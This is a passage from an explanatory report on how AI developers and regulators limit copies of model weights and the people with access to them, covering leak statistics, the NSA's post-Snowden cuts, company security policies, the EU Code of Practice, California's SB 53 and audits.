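Infobae argues that an AI laboratory is now two companies, one that closely guards the model and another that pays salaries and chats on Slack, using the same tools as any ordinary business. It says that Hacktron, Cathedral and the alleged recorder all failed to get past the model's defenses. The distinction helps describe where attackers got in, but none of the three is known to have tested those defenses. Hacktron stopped once it had proof of access, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and a recorder in a conference room can only pick up what people say.

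Nine incidents are also a small and unusual sample. Security firms publicize their successes to win customers, but spy agencies keep quiet, and an AI company may not want to disclose a loss. The delay between the 2023 intrusion and the news of it shows that a count of public cases can miss incidents that have already happened.

Even with no known thefts of weights, the risk could still be high. Five leading developers that had each gone three years without a known theft would have a clean record of 15 company-years. If every theft became public, a true chance of theft of 18% per company per year would still produce that record about 5% of the time. If only half of thefts became public, a true rate of 36% would fit the record equally well. The absence of known thefts therefore rules out little beyond very frequent thefts that companies report.

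The cases more firmly support a narrower conclusion. When full weights leaked, a recipient outside the company already had a copy. In most other cases, people sought documents, messages or conversations, or reached those first. Limiting copies of the weights and access to them doesn't protect this material, which is harder to protect with similar limits.

### Why ideas are harder to contain

The training methods and other insights that improve AI systems are often compact enough to leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as RAND notes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. In 2022, for example, DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of a given amount of computing if developers train it on about 20 tokens of text per weight. DeepMind published this finding, but if it had kept the result secret, someone could have leaked most of it in one sentence.

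| Secret | Size | Time through a cap of 100 bits/s |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of 60 characters | 480 bits | 5 seconds |
| An hour of conversation, as text | 50 kilobytes | 67 minutes |
| 3,000 pages of documents | 9 megabytes | 8 days |
| A 4-bit version of a 1-terabyte model | 250 gigabytes | 630 years |

A cap that protects the weights for centuries does not protect what is listed in the first two rows. Searching people as they leave a sealed room doesn't protect it either, because they can memorize information that fits in a sentence.

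Part of an idea may also be valuable on its own, whereas a small part of the weights usually isn't. A rival that learns only that a certain method works can save months of trying others. A company can also let its researchers use a model through a narrow interface that hides the weights, but it can't hide a technique from the researchers who apply it.

That leaves the first two steps, fewer copies and fewer people with access. RAND's main recommendation for protecting ideas is compartmentalization, which means dividing up information, people and systems so that fewer devices hold an idea and fewer people know all of it. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, its technical Slack channels would not have been open to the whole company, and the intruder would probably have learned less.

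Attackers also need less skill to obtain ideas than to obtain weights. The experts in RAND's 2026 study considered human intelligence (getting information from people) highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 study of weights, experts gave an amateur who tries bribery or extortion at most a 20% chance of success. This difference makes sense because an employee can accidentally reveal an idea in a casual conversation or a conference talk, but not a terabyte of weights.

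Still, a company that wants to protect its ideas also needs to secure its model weights. RAND starts with suitable security for the weights and then adds measures to protect ideas.

### The NSA's cuts after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would reduce access by cutting about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automating much of their work. The agency also began requiring two people for certain sensitive actions.

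By the formula for leaks, if each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 100 reduces the risk from 63% to about 10%. But system administrators were only some of the people who could take documents. If 10,000 other employees each had a 0.01% chance of leaking something they could read, the same cut in administrators would lower the total risk only from 86% to 67%.

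Later cases are consistent with this. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had kept an enormous amount of classified material at home. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor who worked as a translator, printed one secret report and mailed it to a news site. Cutting the number of administrators would not have affected her. These cases don't prove that the cuts failed, because nobody knows how many leaks the cuts prevented.

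It isn't clear that the NSA carried out the plan. In a 2016 report on several of the reforms, partly released the following year, the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number allowed to transfer data, and had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users. The agency also lacked reliable records of how many people had such access when the cuts began.

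Limiting access is easier for AI companies in one respect, because most AI researchers can work without reading the weights, while an intelligence analyst has to read secret reports to do her job. A 90% cut in access could therefore remove a larger share of the risk to a model than it did for the NSA's documents. But to confirm that it had made such a cut, a company would need to have counted the people and programs with access before it started.

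## What developers do and what rules require

In 2024 RAND judged that AI companies could centralize their weights, reduce the number of people with access and harden the interfaces within about a year. If these measures are that quick and easy, companies should have completed them by now and be willing to promise them publicly. In their policies, companies promise parts of this work but give almost no numbers.

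METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve AI companies' policies for handling severe risks from their most capable models. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights. The table shows what eight of them commit to or describe, based on METR's excerpts and, for Anthropic, the company's announcement. A dash means these sources give nothing specific.

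| Developer | People with access | Copies | Interfaces and outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people must authorize access | – | Preliminary limits on outgoing data |
| OpenAI | "Access management" for models with High capability | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on a security level similar to RAND's | Depends on the level | Depends on the level |
| Meta | A core research team, or "a small number of experts" at critical risk | – | – |
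| xAI | – | – | Measures against large-scale copying of a model's reasoning |
| Microsoft | Core research, safety and security teams, for high-risk models | Encrypted | Physical bandwidth limits, "likely" at critical risk |
| Amazon | Members of certain permission groups, with hardware keys | Encrypted, including temporary local copies | – |
| Nvidia | Essential personnel, at first | – | – |

All of these policies are voluntary, and companies revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so some of the wording that METR collected in December 2025 may be out of date.

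### Anthropic

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, about a year after RAND published its recommendations. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Staff computers may run only approved programs, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over an authorized person's account.

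These controls mainly defend against sophisticated groups that don't work for a state. The standard also covers Anthropic's own employees, but according to Anthropic's record of changes, it excludes insiders whom a state has compromised and the sophisticated insiders Habryka and Karnofsky argued about. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, so the standard excludes roughly the people on the access list.

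This gives a company another reason to keep the list of employees with access short. It can meet the standard without being able to stop theft by anyone on that list, whether the list has 20 names or 500. Two-party authorization still makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its standard would prevent it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections. It recommends stricter security for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. The recommendation is for security roughly in line with SL4 once a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of large research teams. For automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls that apply to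 every employee, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most privileges.

The policy also contains some commitments that depend on what competitors do. In one, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This is consistent with the critics' argument that competition makes strict limits burdensome, since a company with a lead can slow down without immediately falling behind.

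### Storing weights in isolation and working on them there

In the 2025 version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic gave storing the weights on a single-purpose isolated network as an example of an interim measure that would be faster or simpler than the full ASL-3 standard. But in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals updated in May 2026, Anthropic says initial discussions have left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years.

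Both statements can be true, because a model that nobody is using is easy to secure. A company only has to copy the weights to a few disconnected machines and delete the other copies. Training, testing and serving a model on a disconnected network is much harder, because hundreds of researchers have to work inside it, using thousands of chips and a constant supply of new code.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its policy recommends SL4 for that situation, and RAND's SL4 requires storage physically separate from the outside world. If both of Anthropic's forecasts are right, the company may have such a model before it can do research on an isolated network.

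The roadmap also includes a "mock secure research environment", one of two long-term security projects. Anthropic doesn't describe it in detail, but it sounds like a trial of how researchers would work under much stricter limits. Such a trial could measure how much work researchers lose under those limits, and publishing the result would give the debate about productivity a figure it lacks. In May the company postponed the deadline for the first phase of these projects from May 15 to September 30, 2026, to free people for more immediate security improvements.

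### OpenAI

OpenAI's written policy is less specific than Anthropic's announcement. The version that METR quotes lists access management as one of six kinds of security practice for models with High capability. It also promises additional safeguards during development for models that reach the next level, Critical.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to staff cleared for them. While the company was developing its o1 model, for example, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared spaces. According to the same report, OpenAI kept much of its own technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them.

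Restricting who may discuss a project mainly protects ideas. Blocking connections by default is more relevant to the weights, but it only controls where data can go. Unless an output rate limit also caps how much data can leave, an attacker who takes over an approved connection could send a terabyte through it.

NDTV reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had said its main code repository doesn't contain the weights. That rules out one possible copy but isn't very surprising, because programmers use code repositories for text files and would normally keep a terabyte of numbers in a separate storage system. The statement doesn't cover how many people can read that system or change the code that loads the weights from it.

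According to the same report, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes weren't always checked for security problems. Unchecked changes are likely to make a narrow interface insecure over time, since one convenient addition could let users extract the weights. OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

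### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind bases the security level it recommends for a model on what the model can do. In the framework that METR quotes, the company recommends level 2 for a model that could help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google.

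Google DeepMind says these levels are in line with RAND's. But RAND's SL2 does not defend against insiders or limit how many people have access. A company could therefore follow the framework and still give hundreds of employees full read access to the weights of a model that helps people build weapons. Google may well do more than its framework recommends. It also says the whole field would have to adopt level 4 security, and Anthropic says much the same about SL4.

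Meta comes closest to promising that only a few people will have access. It says it will limit access to "a small number of experts" for models at critical risk and to a core research team for those at high risk. It doesn't define either group, so a core research team could have 20 members or 200. For models at critical risk, Meta also promises to protect against theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which allows it to weigh security against cost.

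xAI says it already has security sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. That is a claim about the result, and the passage names no limit on people or copies that would help an outsider judge it. xAI is unusual in also promising to defend against distillation of its models' reasoning, a route that limits on the weights leave open.

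Amazon's policy tightens access to model data without centralizing the copies. Engineers need a hardware key and membership in the right group to open the data, but they may make local, temporary copies for experiments if they encrypt them. Encryption protects a forgotten copy from someone who steals the disk, but it does little against an employee who made the copy and has the decryption key.

### The EU's list of security measures

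The European Union has the most detailed public rules on this subject. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify how many copies may exist or how many people may have access to them. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they meet the cybersecurity requirement.

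CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. Following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, according to a passage reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the terms below. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that its security is adequate.

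| Subject | What companies commit to | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights, and alerts if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage | How many copies are too many |
| Authorization | Access only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months | Who needs access |
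| Direct access | A limit on how many people can reach the weights without a hardened interface | The number |
| Interfaces | A security review of all software that gives access to the weights, and hardening by methods such as output rate limits | The rate |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | When it is appropriate |
| Staff | Background checks on people who have, or might get, permission to read or change the weights | How deep the checks go |

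These terms cover all three steps of the measure, including the register that Nevo would put first. They apply to any weights that the public can't download, including those of models that customers use through an API. The commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so companies have a reason to delete old checkpoints.

The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as senior managers and researchers, and the company has to authorize software as well as people. But the limit on direct access covers only people, so a company could report a shorter list by replacing 50 engineers with 50 AI agents that have the same permissions.

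The six-month check is fairly loose. Suppose 200 people have access and 20 of them change jobs each year. If the company removes their permissions only at the next check, each keeps access for three months on average after changing jobs, so at any time about five people have access they no longer need. Removing permissions automatically when someone changes jobs would avoid this.

### How firm the EU's terms are

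A company that signs the Code can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, it might argue that stronger monitoring reduces the risk from insiders as much as limiting the number of people with access would. It can also phase the measures in as its models become more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

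The company has to justify such substitutions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Before selling a model, it has to send the AI Office a report describing its security measures and how far they align with standards or guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. RAND's example limits of 20, 50 and 100 people with access aren't part of the Code, but an official could cite them when asking why a company needs 400.

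The Code requires companies to plan for a minimum set of attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This closely matches RAND's description of OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. A company that follows the Code would therefore need something like SL3, the lowest level at which RAND recommends limiting the number of people with access to the weights.

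The Code's minimum also covers insiders, such as senior managers and senior researchers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of May 2025 is narrower because it excludes the people most able to take the weights. Anthropic signed the Code, so it presumably has to address those insiders separately. The company says it uses other documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond its own policy.

### California and the federal government

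California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties" (quoted by METR). The law therefore requires a policy that covers insiders, but the company chooses what the policy contains.

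SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding, because a company has to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer wrote "no more than 20 people can copy the weights", it would violate its framework by letting a twenty-first person copy them, and the state could seek up to $1 million. A developer that wrote "we strictly limit access" would face little risk of a penalty. Specific promises are therefore more valuable to the public under SB 53, but companies have a reason to avoid making them.

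The US government has done less to limit the number of copies of model weights and the number of people with access to them. A January 2025 rule would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, which could have limited the number of countries with copies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.

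The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allows agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting staff. This could be valuable to a company that can search only the sources it can lawfully access, since a government may know that a job applicant has worked for a foreign intelligence service. But the memorandum addresses only how reliable each person is (*p* in the earlier formula) and lets the company decide how many people have access (*n*).

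| Measure | Status | Effect on people, copies or interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding duty | Adequate cybersecurity, with no specific limits |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitment by companies that sign | A register, a limit on direct access and hardened interfaces |
| California's SB 53 | Binding duty | A published policy on protecting weights, which the company must follow |
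| Memorandum of June 2026 | Offer of help, with no duty for companies | Possible government help with vetting |
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Binding for 18 days | Barred foreign staff from using two models |
| Plan to bar foreign staff from the most advanced models | Press report of an abandoned proposal | None |
| Developers' own policies | Voluntary commitments | General limits on access, with no numbers |
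| OpenAI's changes of 2025 | Press report | Projects limited to cleared staff, and connections blocked by default |

### Published counts

No leading developer appears to have published the number of people with full read access to its weights or the number of copies. Neither figure is in the policies that METR collected or in Anthropic's 2026 policy. The best-known estimate is still Nevo's "hundreds" from August 2024, which came from outside the companies.

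A company can have a good reason to keep details of its defenses secret, because they may help an attacker. That is a strong reason to withhold names and locations but a weak one to withhold totals, since a spy who learns that 40 people can read the weights still has to find out who they are. A company could also publish a range, such as "fewer than 50", together with its definition of access. Without the definition, the dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts would start again.

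Anthropic publishes one number about internal access. It promises to share complete versions of its risk reports with at least 200 employees, so that many people can object if the public version leaves out something important. A developer could set both a minimum number of people who read these reports and a maximum number who can copy the weights, which would partly address the worry that tight security leaves too few people to notice a problem.

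### What outside reviewers check

Outsiders have examined the companies' security, but no public audit seems to have confirmed how many people have access to the weights or how many copies exist. The assessments that Mehta described in 2026 reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. A press account of an assessment is better evidence than a company's own statements, but it doesn't show which requirements the companies missed.

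Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had to plan for independent checks of its risk assessment, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by expert hackers. It had to share the findings with management, but not with the public. Anthropic now promises that about once a year a third party will review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without checking who has access to the weights.

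Companies also obtain standard security certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. An auditor typically checks whether someone approved each person's access and removed it when that person left. A company can pass with 500 authorized people if it has the required records for all of them.

The EU Code could eventually produce better evidence. A company that signs it must give the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews. But the Code calls for outside reviews only where "internal expertise is inadequate", so a company confident in its own experts can argue that it doesn't need one. The public would see at most a summary of what the AI Office receives.

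Auditing the number of copies is harder than auditing the list of people with access. An auditor can easily check that the copies on a register exist, but the danger comes from copies missing from the register. If ten of a company's 10,000 storage servers hold unregistered copies, an auditor who inspects 100 servers at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten. She would have to inspect about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching every server automatically for very large files would be more practical, and the auditor could test the search by hiding a few dummy files.

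### RAND's one-year estimate

Anthropic's experience partly supports RAND. Within about a year of RAND's report, the company had introduced two-party authorization and a first version of its limits on outgoing data. It was still doing competitive research, so these controls can't have been ruinously expensive. But Anthropic may have started work on them before the report came out.

There is much less evidence that any company has fully carried out the measure. The reported assessments were below SL3, and OpenAI was still planning its "next internal security sprint" in November 2026, according to NDTV. By July 2027, three years after RAND's report, Anthropic aims to complete most items on a list of security improvements meant to protect its weights and training from attack. The public version doesn't give the items, so some may not concern copies or access.

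Slow progress is compatible with RAND's estimate of how quickly companies could act. A company that cares more about developing AI quickly than about security may not try. Anthropic's decision to delay long-term projects in favor of more urgent ones suggests that skilled security staff are also scarce. Either explanation could hold even if a determined company could complete the measure in a year.

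Of the three steps, finding another way for people to do the work they did with direct access probably takes the longest, because it requires new software, security reviews and changes in how they work. An administrator can remove 400 people's permissions in an afternoon, and a search for large files can find most stray copies within weeks. The public record fits this pattern. Anthropic announced two-party authorization without qualification but called its data limits preliminary, and a year later it was still planning a mock version of a secure research environment. A company a year into this work may therefore have cut its access list but still have many researchers asking for exceptions.
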